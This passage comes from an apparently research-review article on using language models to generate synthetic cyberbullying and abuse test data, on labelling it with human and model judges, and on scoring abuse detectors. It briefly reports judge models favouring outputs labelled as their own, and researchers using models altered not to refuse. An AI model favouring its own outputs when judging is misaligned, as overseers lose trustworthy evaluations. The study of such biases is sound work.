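Searching for standard refusal phrases misses some refusals. After that search, Zhang and colleagues ran a second filter for outputs that carried a disclaimer or discussed hate speech in general terms without speaking as the persona. This filter caught a further 8.6% of outputs overall and 14% of Claude's.

The texts lost to refusals would also have differed from the ones that remain. Zhang and colleagues assigned each part of the embedding space to the model whose texts were nearest. Claude wrote 2.4% of the texts but accounted for 5.8% of the space, so its texts added more variety on average than Llama's.

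Using several generators makes up for some of the variety that a single model lacks. Tripto, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model Is Not a Crowd*, compared comments from 35 models with more than 2 million human comments on YouTube videos. A single model covered the common themes under a video but repeated itself and missed other themes. Combining up to about 15 models per video, and assigning each a topic or tone, brought the comments closer to the human ones, which were still more varied. Tripto and colleagues removed toxic comments from their data, so this is only indirect evidence about abuse.

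HateBench and PersonaHate both cover attacks on protected groups, the kind of abuse developers train models hardest to avoid. A model that refuses to insult a religion may mock someone's slow 5K time. Models therefore probably refuse fewer requests for bullying comments, but the comments they produce can still be far from what a bully would write.

### Softening and exaggeration

SynBullying is a set of group chats among eleven fictional teenagers. All three generators used to make it completed their conversations. Kazemi and colleagues compared these chats with an English translation of the WhatsApp role-play by Italian schoolchildren that supplied the four starting situations. They classed a message as toxic if ToxicBERT, a trained classifier, scored it at 0.5 or higher, and they counted swear words using a list. The last row of the table uses labels from GPT-4o, which acted as the judge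 model.

| | Human role-play | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 | Grok-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic messages | 19.21% | 1.95% | 15.42% | 39.80% |
| Swear words per 100 tokens | 0.78 | 0.03 | 0.26 | 1.36 |
| Messages with positive sentiment | 30.38% | 48.72% | 49.70% | 39.24% |
| Messages with neutral sentiment | 44.75% | 33.88% | 17.61% | 14.87% |
| Messages with negative sentiment | 24.86% | 17.40% | 32.70% | 45.88% |
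| Harmful messages, according to GPT-4o | 36.36% | 34.53% | 38.64% | 53.56% |

Compared with the schoolchildren, GPT-4o wrote about a tenth as many toxic messages, although the instructions called for strong language, and Grok-2 wrote about twice as many. Llama 3.3 came closest on toxicity, but it swore only a third as often. All three wrote far fewer neutral messages than the schoolchildren. Much of a real group chat is probably filler such as "ok", "when?" and "what did he say", and the models seem to produce little of it.

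ToxicBERT rates hardly any of GPT-4o's messages as toxic, yet GPT-4o labelled about as many of them harmful as it did in the role-play. ToxicBERT reacts largely to hostile wording, while a judge that reads the whole conversation can also count a polite exclusion such as "Maybe sit this one out, we'd all have more fun." GPT-4o's bullies may rely heavily on such remarks. GPT-4o may also label its own mild messages harmful too readily, as it did to some extent in the role-play, where it marked 36% of messages and human annotators marked 30%.

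A test set from GPT-4o alone would therefore contain almost no crude abuse, and one from Grok-2 would contain far too much. Either could still be useful if the tester discloses the imbalance. Politely worded bullying is a hard test for a detector, while a set full of swearing checks whether it catches the obvious cases. Neither set gives a fair estimate of how much bullying a detector would catch in a school group chat.

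The same model can be too mild with one prompt and too harsh with another. In *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents*, Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues (2025) had six models reply to political posts on X in place of 1,186 real users, then scored the replies for toxicity with Perspective API. About 5% of the real users' replies were toxic. Models given only a user's political leaning wrote very few toxic replies. When they were given the user's biography and 30 of their tweets instead, toxicity rose, and Google's models exceeded the human rate. Most models wrote replies more toxic than the typical tweet in the sample they were given.

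Nudo and colleagues use the term "generative exaggeration" for a model's tendency to pick up a person's most noticeable habits and overdo them. In their study, 87% of the human tweets had no emoji and 96% had no hashtags, while over 49% of Mistral's replies contained them. The rainbow emoji appeared nearly 20 times as often in DeepSeek's replies as in the human ones. The study covers only American politics, but a tester who shows a generator a few real bullying messages will probably see similar exaggeration, such as a bully who always writes in capitals because one example did.

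### Roles, jokes and escalation

In a September 2026 follow-up, Kazemi and colleagues moved from the toxicity and swearing in single messages to how the SynBullying conversations unfold and who does what in them, again using the role-play as the human standard. For most comparisons they report the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far two sets of proportions each lie from their average. It ranges from 0 when the sets are identical to about 0.69 (with natural logarithms) when they do not overlap.

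Because the divergence compares proportions, it can miss a large difference in amount. In the role-play, ToxicBERT's average score was 0.268 for bullies' messages, 0.243 for their supporters', 0.178 for the victim's supporters' and 0.055 for the victim's. If a generator doubled all four scores, each role's share of the total would stay the same and the divergence would be 0. Something close to that happened with Grok-2, which had the lowest divergence of the three models on toxicity by role (0.0123) but the largest error in the scores themselves. Its scores differed from the human ones by 0.179 on average, and the human scores average only 0.186. GPT-4o's scores averaged only about 0.03, which is 0.155 too low.

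Swearing shows the same effect. Grok-2's bullies scored 37.64 for profanity and the human bullies 8.73, yet the divergence was only 0.0068. Kazemi and colleagues call GPT-4o the closest match to the role-play on swearing, but its divergence was higher, at 0.0277, and its comments contained almost no swearing. Readers who see a low divergence in a paper about synthetic data should also check the raw averages.

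The raw figures for each role differ more than the divergences suggest:

| | Human role-play | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 | Grok-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all messages that bullies write | 28.74% | 18.22% | 26.18% | 27.78% |
| Share of all messages that the victim's supporters write | 28.65% | 43.40% | 31.12% | 32.25% |
| Apology or defence in messages by the victim's supporters | 24.68% | 71.01% | 80.72% | 99.06% |
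| Humour in bullies' messages | 13.33% | 10.7% | 5.56% | 3.09% |
| Humour in messages by the victim's supporters | 5.41% | 0.14% | 0.10% | 0% |
| "You" and similar words in bullies' messages | 7.51% | 3.61% | 5.99% | 4.93% |

Grok-2 and Llama 3.3 divided the lines among the roles much as the schoolchildren did. GPT-4o gave the bullies fewer lines and the victim's friends many more, so the victim seemed to have much more support than in the schoolchildren's conversations.

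To measure power, Kazemi and colleagues had a GPT model count commands and accusations. In the role-play, these made up 9.05% of the bullies' messages and 4.84% of the victims', but 19.75% of those from the victim's supporters, who were presumably telling the bullies to stop. In the messages generated by all three models, bullies still used commands and accusations more often than victims did. The bullies' supporters used them most in GPT-4o's messages, the two groups of supporters used them equally often in Grok-2's, and all the roles were more alike in Llama 3.3's.

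The generators are least accurate when they imitate the victim's supporters. In the human role-play, only a quarter of supporters' messages were apologies or defence, which the study groups together as repair. The rest were jokes, accusations, chatter and some insults. Grok-2's supporters did almost nothing except defend. Grok-2 also never had a bully apologise or make excuses, which the human bullies did in 1.43% of their messages. Supporters matter for a test because they write many of the harmless messages. Real supporters are often rude to the bully, and a detector may wrongly flag their messages. If every synthetic supporter is earnest and polite, the test will probably underestimate the false positive rate.

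The generated messages also contain too little humour. Among the schoolchildren, humour came mostly from the bullies and their friends, and Grok-2's messages contained less than a quarter as much. These counts are rough because a GPT model labelled which messages were funny.

The mix of abuse also differed between the schoolchildren's role-play and the models' messages. General insults were the largest category in the role-play, at 41.91%, and in all three synthetic sets. Grok-2 and Llama 3.3 wrote too many sexist insults and insults about relatives, and Grok-2 also wrote racist ones, which the schoolchildren never used. GPT-4o wrote too few messages that mocked someone's body or urged others to join in.

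To track escalation, Kazemi and colleagues cut each conversation into 20 equal slices and averaged the toxicity in each. Toxicity in the schoolchildren's quarrels started high, rose again around the middle and fell towards the end. GPT-4o followed this pattern most closely, with a correlation of 0.55 (1 would be a perfect match), but its toxicity was far lower. Llama 3.3 had a correlation of 0.49 and came by far the closest to the children's level of toxicity. Grok-2's correlation was −0.33, so its toxicity tended to rise where the children's fell. Its divergence was still only 0.0067, because each slice holds roughly a twentieth of the total toxicity whether the curve rises or falls.

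### What human readers notice

Kazemi and colleagues also asked three academics, a social scientist and two computer scientists, to read 99 extracts of up to 20 messages without knowing which were synthetic. The readers decided whether each extract contained cyberbullying in the strict sense and rated it from 1 to 5 on three other questions.

| | Human role-play | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 | Grok-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
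| Extracts with cyberbullying | 100% | 66.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Fits the scenario | 4.73 | 4.57 | 4.74 | 4.94 |
| People behave as their roles suggest | 4.51 | 3.94 | 4.40 | 4.71 |
| Plausible exchange between teenagers | 4.38 | 4.11 | 4.36 | 4.04 |

The majority of readers found no cyberbullying in 8 of GPT-4o's 24 extracts, which is why it scored 66.7%. A tester who labelled whole conversations as bullying because the prompt had asked for it would mislabel a good part of GPT-4o's output. The readers' ratings are less useful for judging which set is most realistic, because nearly all were 4 or 5 and the readers were well past school age. Grok-2's characters scored higher than the real schoolchildren for behaving like bullies and victims, probably because exaggerated characters are easy to recognise. The readers' agreement on these three questions was close to chance by kappa, a measure that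 corrects for lucky matches. Kazemi and colleagues attribute this to the bunching of ratings at 4 and 5, and a measure that allows for such bunching gave 0.79 or more.

Other work also suggests that people readily accept generated text as human. Zhang and colleagues found that human annotators judged 59% of the PersonaHate texts they checked to be written by people. Software is better at telling the two apart. Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, had nine open models reply to real posts on X, Bluesky and Reddit in the style of particular users. A small classifier trained to distinguish the generated replies from human ones was right at least 85% of the time when the models worked from a description of the user. Even with the best settings for the models, it was right 70–80% of the time, compared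 with 50% for guessing. The toxicity score was among the most useful clues on all three platforms, and on X and Reddit it became more important after the researchers had tuned the other differences away.

Pagan and colleagues also found that describing a persona did little or nothing to make replies look human, while adding ten examples of the user's own writing helped. Lee and colleagues found that personas make comments more varied, but more varied comments aren't necessarily more realistic. A tester with some human comments can run the same check as Pagan and colleagues, then look at which features distinguish the synthetic replies from the human ones.

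SynBullying compares its generated conversations with only ten human ones, which children acted out in four scenarios, all of them school quarrels. Almost half of the 2,192 human messages come from the scenario about a ballet invitation, and only 130 from the one about extra homework. One conversation had fewer than ten messages, so Kazemi and colleagues left it out of the ratings. The children knew that adults would read their messages, and may have sworn more or less than usual as a result. The messages are also translations, which can make an insult milder or harsher. Llama 3.3 matched the human data most closely overall, but ten other conversations might have favoured another model.

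### A narrow stock of insults

Even a generator that never refuses may repeat a few insults more often than people do. Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko (2025), in *‹think› So let's replace this phrase with insult... ‹/think›*, used versions of Llama 3, Qwen3 and Cogito that researchers had altered not to refuse, and had them rewrite neutral sentences in toxic language. The human-written toxic sentences contained 390 different insults, and the ten generated sets contained between 293 and 386. The bigger difference was in repetition. One swear word appeared 15,413 times in the text from the largest Qwen3 model, against 2,678 times in the human data, so a test set made from that text would mostly measure whether a detector recognises that word.

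A varied overall vocabulary can hide a narrow range of insults. In SynBullying, GPT-4o had the most varied vocabulary by a measure that adjusts for length, scoring 75.5 against 56.3 for the schoolchildren, even though it hardly swore. Sample size also matters. Nudo and colleagues found that the models' replies used a wider range of words than human tweets in small batches, but as the batches grew the models repeated themselves and the human writers overtook them. Reading 50 replies won't reveal a narrow range of insults, but counting the distinct insults in the whole abusive half of the dataset, and how often each one occurs, probably will.

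Researchers have also trained models on generated abuse and tested them on human abuse. Poor results suggest that the generated examples lack something the human ones have. Pletenev and colleagues trained a model to rewrite toxic sentences politely. It scored 0.481 on a combined measure of politeness, faithfulness and fluency when trained on human examples, but only 0.428 to 0.459 when trained on generated ones, and no more than 0.362 when the generators had started from negative reviews. They blame the narrow vocabulary of the generated examples, but their figures only partly support this. The model trained on the set with the fewest insults, 293, left 37 different insults in its test output, while one trained on a set with 342 left 45. Something else about the generated text, perhaps how well it kept the meaning of the original, must also affect the results.

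SynBullying gave a similar result for detection. Kazemi and colleagues trained a small classifier on nine of the ten human role-play conversations and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each conversation, and got an F1 of 0.68 on harmful messages. Classifiers trained only on synthetic conversations scored 0.49 with data from GPT-4o, 0.51 with Grok-2 and 0.53 with Llama 3.3. Adding Llama's conversations to the human ones raised the score from 0.682 to 0.687, too small a change to mean much with ten conversations, and adding GPT-4o's lowered it to 0.658.

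The usefulness of generated examples also seems to depend on the kind of abuse. *LLM-Based Synthetic Datasets* (Kruschwitz and Schmidhuber, 2024) reports experiments on six datasets in which generated examples helped classifiers detect patronising and condescending language but not hate speech, possibly because condescension is polite on the surface, so a model's safety training interferes less with generating it.

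In *ToxiGAN*, Li, Fillies and Paschke (2026) use a language model only to write neutral sentences, because they believe language models asked for toxic text tend to return something sanitised or generic. They train a separate, much smaller generator on real toxic posts, pushing its output away from the neutral sentences. Across four hate speech datasets, classifiers trained with this output did better on average than those trained with toxic text from GPT-4o or GPT-4.1. The approach needs real abuse to start from, which bullying researchers often don't have.

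## Deciding which replies count as abuse

Each reply in the test set must be labelled as abusive or not before a detector can be scored. The label can come from the instruction given to the generator, from people who read the reply, or from a judge model. All of these sources produce some wrong labels, and a detector that classifies a mislabelled reply correctly is marked wrong.

### Labels from the instruction

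The easiest way to label a reply is by what the tester requested, so a reply counts as harassment if the tester asked for a harassing one. This label records the intended content, which readers can't see from the reply itself, but it is wrong whenever the generator wrote something else.

In the HateBench reproduction, some requests for neutral text produced hate, and some requests for negative text did not. Becker and colleagues made 2,754 requests for negative text in plain wording, but their judge model found only 734 hateful texts among all the plainly worded outputs, so at most 27% of those requests produced hate. A tester would discard another 1,139 outputs that were refusals or otherwise unusable, but at least 881 harmless texts would still have the label "hateful".

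Labels based on assigned roles have the same weakness. In the schoolchildren's WhatsApp role-play, bullies and their supporters wrote 55% of the messages, but human annotators marked only 30% of all messages as harmful. Even if every harmful message came from the bullies' side, close to half of that side's messages were harmless. A whole conversation can also lack the bullying it was meant to contain, like the GPT-4o extracts in which human readers saw none.

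The instruction is more useful for checking the other labels. If a tester asked for trolling and every reader labels the reply harmless, someone should reread it.

### Labels from people

Human labels are the usual standard, but people disagree about some kinds of abuse much more than others. Kazemi and colleagues cite human agreement figures from annotation guidelines that Van Hee and colleagues published in 2015. Annotators reached a kappa of 0.69 when deciding whether a message was harmful, 0.66 for insults, and 0.0 for defamation, which is no better than chance. Defamation is probably so hard to label because annotators have to know whether a claim is false, and the message seldom shows that.

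GPT-4o also did badly on defamation, with an F1 of 0.11 against the human labels. Kazemi and colleagues reasonably blame the difficulty of the category rather than the model. The human figure also matters for testing, because if two careful people agree no more often than chance, the labels are close to arbitrary and no detector's score on them means much. A tester should merge defamation into a wider category or leave it out.

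Researchers can also raise agreement by dropping annotators. Yu, Blanco and Hong (2022), in *Hate Speech and Counter Speech Detection*, collected five crowd-worker labels for each of 6,846 Reddit replies. They estimated how competent each worker was, threw out the labels of the weakest, and repeated this until a measure of agreement reached 0.6. The 2,095 replies that never reached it went into a separate, lower-grade set. Dropping annotators removes careless workers, but it can also remove people who honestly read a reply differently. Recording how many annotators called each reply abusive, as well as the majority label, preserves some of that disagreement.

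### Labels from a judge model

A judge model is cheap and spares people from reading abuse. Becker and colleagues spent about $15 on running OpenAI's models, including the judge. Kazemi and colleagues tested GPT-4o as a judge on the 2,192 role-play messages, which experts had already labelled:

| | GPT-4o: harmful | GPT-4o: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts: harmful | 548 | 116 | 664 |
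| Experts: harmless | 249 | 1,279 | 1,528 |
| Total | 797 | 1,395 | 2,192 |

GPT-4o agreed with the experts on 83% of the messages, with a kappa of 0.627. The kappa between humans was slightly higher, at 0.69, but it was measured before the role-play, on different messages. GPT-4o labelled harmless messages as harmful about twice as often as the reverse.

Suppose a detector matched the experts on every message but was graded against GPT-4o's labels. It would flag 664 messages, 548 of which GPT-4o also labels harmful, for a precision of 0.825. GPT-4o labels 797 messages harmful in total, so the detector's recall would be 0.688 and its F1 would be 0.75. A detector that copied GPT-4o's labels, mistakes included, would score 1.00 while wrongly flagging 249 of the 1,528 messages the experts consider harmless, or 16%. With labels like these, a detector may score 0.85 instead of 0.75 just because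 it labels messages more like GPT-4o does.

Kazemi and colleagues tested the judge only on the role-play, so its accuracy on the synthetic messages could be better or worse. Its accuracy also varied with the kind of abuse. GPT-4o did best on insults about relatives (F1 of 0.71) and someone's body (0.66), where the wording makes the abuse obvious, and much worse on messages that encourage others to join in (0.48).

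Becker and colleagues checked their judge, GPT-5-mini, by running it on the original HateBench texts, which already had human labels, and by labelling 900 of their new texts by hand.

| | Original texts | New texts |
|---|---|---|
| Texts checked | 7,838 | 900 |
| Same label as the humans | 6,772 (86.4%) | 788 (87.6%) |
| Harmless text called hateful | 748 | 58 |
| Hateful text called harmless | 270 | 19 |
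| Refusal called harmless | none in the set | 33 |
| Other mismatches | 48 | 2 |

Most of the judge's errors were harmless texts that it labelled hateful, 70% in the original set and just over half in the new one. Its label differed from the human label on 36% of the new texts by OPT, one of the small open models, but on only 1% of those by GPT-3.5. On the original texts, its F1 was 0.754 for texts about Asian people and 0.959 for texts about Christians, so a detector's apparent weakness on one group may be partly due to the judge's mistakes. The judge's overall F1 was 0.865, about the same as that of the best detector it was used to grade, TweetHate, a trained classifier that scored 0.864 in the original study.

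Newer judges still overreact to particular words. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, compared language models with crowd workers on 1.25 million comments from news sites. Among comments that the crowd considered harmless, Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 12% of those without the word "you" or a related form, and 51% of those with four or more. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10%. To test whether the word itself was the cause, they replaced "you" with "they" in clearly harmless replies from deep in a thread, and the share that Haiku flagged fell from 28.4% to 19.5%. All seven language models they tested flagged comments containing "you" too often.

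This matters for bullying because most replies to a post address the person who wrote it. The friendly reply about the flatter loaf uses "you" twice, so a judge with this habit might call it abusive. An overall kappa doesn't show where the errors fall, so a tester has to count the judge's errors separately for replies with and without "you", and for long and short replies.

A random sample of human labels can correct a judge's totals. Suppose the judge labels 50% of 1,000 replies abusive. People then label a random 200 of the 1,000 and find 40% abusive, while the judge labels 52% of the same 200 abusive. The judge is 12 points too high on the sample, so the corrected estimate for the whole set is 38%. The same subtraction works for each cell of the table of flagged and unflagged replies, and recall and precision can then be calculated from the corrected counts. Yue and Vance use a more refined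 version that selects comments for human labelling with known probabilities, favouring the most informative ones. In their simulations, its error margins were reliable with 250 or more human labels.

### One model family in every role

A test becomes circular when one model, or one developer's family of models, writes the replies, labels them and acts as the detector. If that model or family doesn't classify polite exclusion as abuse, it will label such a reply harmless and then fail to flag it, and the test will count the miss as a correct answer.

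In the HateBench reproduction, OpenAI's moderation model probably benefited from being scored against labels from another OpenAI model, GPT-5-mini. On the new texts, which GPT-5-mini had labelled, it had the highest F1 at 0.891, well ahead of Perspective at 0.835. On the original texts, which humans had labelled, TweetHate led with 0.844 and OpenAI's model scored 0.838. Becker and colleagues think the shared use of OpenAI models explains the lead on the new texts. However, the two sets also contain different texts from different generators, so the labels may not be the only cause. Scoring every detector on the same texts against both human and GPT-5-mini labels would show whether the labels explain the lead.

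Several studies have tested whether models favour their own writing. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), models ranked answers to medical questions, including their own, and each placed its own answer 1.22 places higher on average than the other judges did. Even models with some of the weakest answers did this. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a much smaller effect, with two judges raising the win rates of their own model families by 3.80% and 2.63%.

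Such figures are hard to interpret because, as *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out, a model may prefer its own text because that text is better. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by having ten models judge sets of story constraints picked from a shared list, which carry no writing style. When the judges had no information about who had picked each set, they no longer preferred their own. They gave higher scores to sets labelled as their own, whether or not the label was true.

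None of these studies concerns abuse, and a model that ranks its own answers highly may not be lenient towards its own insults. In SynBullying, GPT-4o showed no sign of leniency towards its own messages. Shared blind spots seem a bigger danger than a judge favouring its own messages. Hiding from the judge which model wrote each reply is still an easy way to remove the risk that Chae and colleagues found.

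It also helps to use a generator, judge and detector from different developers, or to have several judges vote. Kath and colleagues describe a project in which three language models voted on 48,330 labels for media bias, and classifiers trained on the result did as well as those trained on human labels. But voting cancels only the errors that the judges don't share. If all the judges give too much weight to the word "you", for example, voting won't correct the error. *Rating the Raters* (2026), which tests language models on a hate speech corpus, also warns that models with high benchmark accuracy may still be poor substitutes for human annotators. Some human labels are therefore necessary, even if they cover only a sample.

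### Intent, repetition and power

Strictly, cyberbullying requires intent, repetition and an imbalance of power, and labels can't record any of these that the text doesn't show. Platforms' rules still rely on intent. *The unappreciated role of intent in algorithmic moderation of abusive content on social media* (Wang, Koneru and colleagues, 2025), an essay in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*, quotes several of these rules as of May 2024. Twitter's described hateful groups as those that promote hateful conduct "systematically and intentionally". Instagram let people share hate speech to challenge it if they made that purpose clear. TikTok's rules covered content that "intends to or does attack" a group, so content could break them without intent.

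The datasets that researchers use to build and test detectors mostly leave intent out. Wang and colleagues reviewed 42 papers that introduced abuse datasets. Twenty mentioned intent in the instructions to annotators, 15 gave annotators some context, and 14 asked who the target was. Only three did all of these things.

In *Aggressive, Repetitive, Intentional, Visible, and Imbalanced*, Ziems, Vigfusson and Morstatter (2020) showed annotators the full thread around each tweet, plus up to 15 recent tweets in which its author had mentioned the same people. Three annotators, who had all passed a short quiz, judged each tweet on several criteria separately. The researchers had already used a classifier to pick out aggressive tweets, so bullying should have been more common in their sample than on Twitter in general.

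| Criterion | Tweets that met it | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive language | 74.8% | 0.23 |
| Repetition | 6.6% | 0.18 |
| Harmful intent | 16.1% | 0.42 |
| Visible to others | 30.1% | 0.51 |
| Author more powerful than target | 3.1% | 0.10 |
| Cyberbullying | 0.7% | 0.18 |

Annotators agreed most on visibility, which they could judge from likes and replies. Repetition was defined by a count, at least two aggressive messages to the same target, but agreement on it was still poor, probably because annotators differed on which messages were aggressive. Only about 39 of the 5,537 tweets in the final set counted as cyberbullying.

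Language models also have trouble judging intent. Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026), in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, tested four models on news comments and other collections. On the news comments, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both had a recall of 0.92 when one label covered every kind of harm. When the models had to judge only whether the author had harmful intent, recall fell to 0.33 and 0.25 respectively. The intent labels came from GPT-4.1's scores, so the intent test compares one model's judgments with another's. The same models often flagged joking or quoted words as unsafe.

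A tester is better off asking annotators a question they can answer, such as whether a reader would take the reply as an attack on the post's author. To test for repetition or power, a tester can easily write the evidence into a synthetic thread, for example by adding three earlier jibes from the same account or having six accounts make the same joke.

### What the parent post changes

The most basic piece of context is the parent post. In *Abuse is Contextual, What about NLP?* (Menini, Palmero Aprosio and Tonelli, 2021), crowd workers labelled 8,018 tweets with the preceding conversation in view. About three months later, the same pool of workers labelled the tweets alone. They labelled 18% of the tweets abusive when they saw them alone and 10% when they saw the conversation. Swearing explains much of the gap. The correlation between swear words and the abusive label was 0.77 for tweets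 seen alone and 0.39 in context. In one example, a user swears and says they are hanging up, which sounds hostile until the earlier tweet shows that they are joining in a joke about a phone call.

Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context*, had people label 10,000 news comments with the parent comment in view and compared the results with older labels given without it. The yes-or-no label stayed the same for 94.7% of the comments. The effect may look much weaker here because most of the comments were harmless either way, so their labels had little room to change. Yue and Vance, counting nearly the same comments, found that the original raters called 7.2% toxic, while the raters who saw the parent called only 1.2% toxic. The two groups were different people, which may account for some of the drop.

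Context can also make a reply look worse. Yu and colleagues collected Reddit exchanges that contained hate words, and had different groups of people label each reply with and without its parent. In one exchange, the parent comment says a woman deserves to be hit with a chair, and the reply is "A brick is more effective." Alone, the reply seems neutral. Of the replies that people judged hateful with the parent in view, 34.2% had seemed neutral without it. Of the replies that opposed someone else's hate, 55.1% had seemed neutral and 18.7% hateful. (The paper's prose reads these percentages in the other direction, but the rows of its table add up to 100 only this way.)

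Whether context makes a reply look more or less abusive probably depends on the material. Much of the swearing in the Twitter sample was between friends, which the conversation made clear. The Reddit threads, however, were already hostile. A synthetic test is likely to contain both effects, since the parent post can make teasing look kinder and trolling look more personal.

Showing annotators the parent post also causes some errors. *Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations* (2021) examined 1,070 tweets whose labels had changed when annotators saw the context. In 31% of these, the context had no particular importance, and the tone of the earlier tweet had apparently swayed some annotators. Others may not read the context. In preliminary tests for *Toxicity Detection* (2020), workers who saw several earlier comments tended to ignore them. The researchers then showed only the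 parent comment and the discussion title, and asked whether the parent was less, more or equally toxic than the reply, which workers could answer only by reading the parent.

Detectors can also benefit from seeing the parent. *Context Matters* (Alharthi, Alharthi and colleagues, 2025) tested four classifiers on pairs of tweets and replies and found consistent evidence of substantial gains from adding features of the parent tweet. Xenos and colleagues found that adding the parent text reduced Perspective's errors only on comments that people had scored noticeably differently when they saw the context. Claude Haiku still overreacted to "you" when it saw the parent. Where both the reply and its parent addressed someone, it flagged 36% of harmless first-level replies and 50% of those five or more levels down.

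The detector and the annotators should therefore get the same text. If annotators read the post but the detector gets only the reply, the detector is marked wrong for missing the brick comment, although the reply alone contains nothing hateful. If annotators read only the reply but the detector also gets the post, it is marked wrong for correctly allowing a joke between friends. SynBullying has the first mismatch because its classifier received one message at a time.

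Some detectors receive only the reply, while others also receive the parent post. To test both kinds, a tester needs one set of labels from people who saw the parent post and another from people who did not. The tester should grade each detector against the labels from people who saw the same text it received. Any judge model should also receive that text, without role names such as "bully".

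## Scoring a detector

Once every reply has a label, the tester runs the detector and counts the replies it flags. The same detector can look excellent or nearly useless depending on the harmless replies in the test set, the detector's threshold, and how rare abuse is on the platform.

### Why abusive replies are not enough

A test set that contains only abusive replies, like the one Lee and colleagues used, measures only recall, so a detector that flags everything scores 100%. Accuracy, precision and F1 add no information. Accuracy, the share of replies the detector gets right, equals recall on such a set. Precision is always 1.00 because there are no harmless replies to flag by mistake, so F1 only inflates recall, turning 0.80 into 0.89.

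Some real detectors come close to flagging everything. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, tested nine general language models on about 1,400 texts from seven safety datasets, roughly half of them harmful. Many of the texts are requests to chatbots rather than comments, and most of the models date from 2024. Six of them show how far recall and the false positive rate can part ways:

| Model | Recall | False positive rate |
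|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 92.5% | 27.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.3% | 84.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 89.8% | 40.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 80.6% | 9.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 73.9% | 15.1% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 45.9% | 9.8% |

Llama 3.1 8B would tie for first place if scored only on the harmful texts, but it classified just 54% of the whole set correctly, barely better than chance.

The false positive rate also depends on which harmless replies the test includes. Hu found that even the better-balanced models raised more false alarms on XSTest, a set of innocent requests that sound dangerous, than on a set of chatbot conversations. The harmless replies in a bullying test can be divided the same way, into those that resemble bullying, such as friendly teasing, and ordinary ones, such as "Well done!" A rate averaged over both kinds mostly reflects how many of each the tester wrote, so it is better to report a separate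 rate for each.

### Comparing detectors at the same false positive rate

Thresholds are hard to compare across detectors, because a score of 0.5 from one doesn't mean the same as 0.5 from another. Hu compared six open models' confidence with how often they were right, and all six were overconfident. Rescaling each model's confidence with a single number cut the mismatch by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 without changing any verdict or the order in which the model ranked the texts. But a threshold of 0.7 could still flag different texts before and after rescaling.

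Suppose two detectors produce these results on the same replies (the numbers are invented):

| Threshold | Detector A: recall | Detector A: false positive rate | Detector B: recall | Detector B: false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.58 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.12 | 0.72 | 0.03 |
| 0.3 | 0.93 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.96 | 0.38 | 0.91 | 0.12 |

At the usual threshold of 0.5, detector A catches more abuse than detector B, but it also flags four times as many harmless replies. When the thresholds are set so that both flag 5% of harmless replies, B catches 83% of the abuse and A only 70%. B also catches more when both flag 12%. B is therefore the better detector, which a comparison at 0.5 alone would not show.

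Detectors should be compared at a false positive rate that a platform could accept. Platforms adjust their thresholds to keep false positives acceptable. Meta estimated in its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes, and described raising the thresholds of its automated systems in response.

Testers can compare detectors across all thresholds instead of choosing a single one. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under a curve that plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold moves. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen abusive comment scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. AUROC gives as much weight to thresholds that flag half of all harmless comments as to realistic ones, so it helps to also report recall at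 a low false positive rate, such as 1%. Measuring this takes many harmless comments. With only 100, 1% is a single comment, and a detector that flags none of them could still flag nearly 3% of harmless comments in general.

Separating the two kinds of measure can change whether a modification counts as an improvement. Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, tested Jev and Laya, two models that take written instructions but return a choice or a probability instead of text. They gave the models similar past cases along with each post. Jev generally became better at telling harmful posts from harmless ones. With Laya, the cases often changed how many posts it flagged without making it better at telling the two apart. In such a case F1 could rise or fall, but changing the threshold would have had the same effect.

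Some detectors return only a yes or no, which makes a fair comparison harder. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) compared eight language models and moderation systems, plus Perspective API, on 300 social media posts containing slurs. They used a threshold of 0.5 for ShieldGemma, Google's guard model, and 0.7 for Perspective. Llama Guard 3 gave only a verdict, and OpenAI does not disclose its moderation model's threshold. Any two of these systems could differ in their results partly because of their thresholds.

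A tester can compare a scoring detector with a yes-or-no detector in two ways. The tester can move the scoring detector's threshold until both detectors have the same false positive rate, and then compare their recall. Or, if the yes-or-no detector is a language model, the tester can use the probability it assigns to the answer "flag" as a score, as Hu did. Some companies hide these probabilities, as OpenAI does for GPT-5.4 mini.

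### Precision where abuse is rare

Recall and the false positive rate describe how a detector treats each kind of reply. Precision also depends on prevalence, the share of comments that are abusive in the place where the detector is used:

precision = (recall × prevalence) / (recall × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence))

The numerator of precision is the share of all comments that are both abusive and flagged. The denominator is that share plus the share that are harmless but flagged.

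A detector with a recall of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.05 has a precision of 94.7% on a balanced test set. On a platform where 1% of comments are abusive, 10,000 comments include 100 abusive ones, of which the detector flags 90. It also flags 5% of the 9,900 harmless ones, or 495. Of its 585 flags, 90 are right, a precision of 15.4%. If 0.5% of comments are abusive, precision drops to 8.3%.

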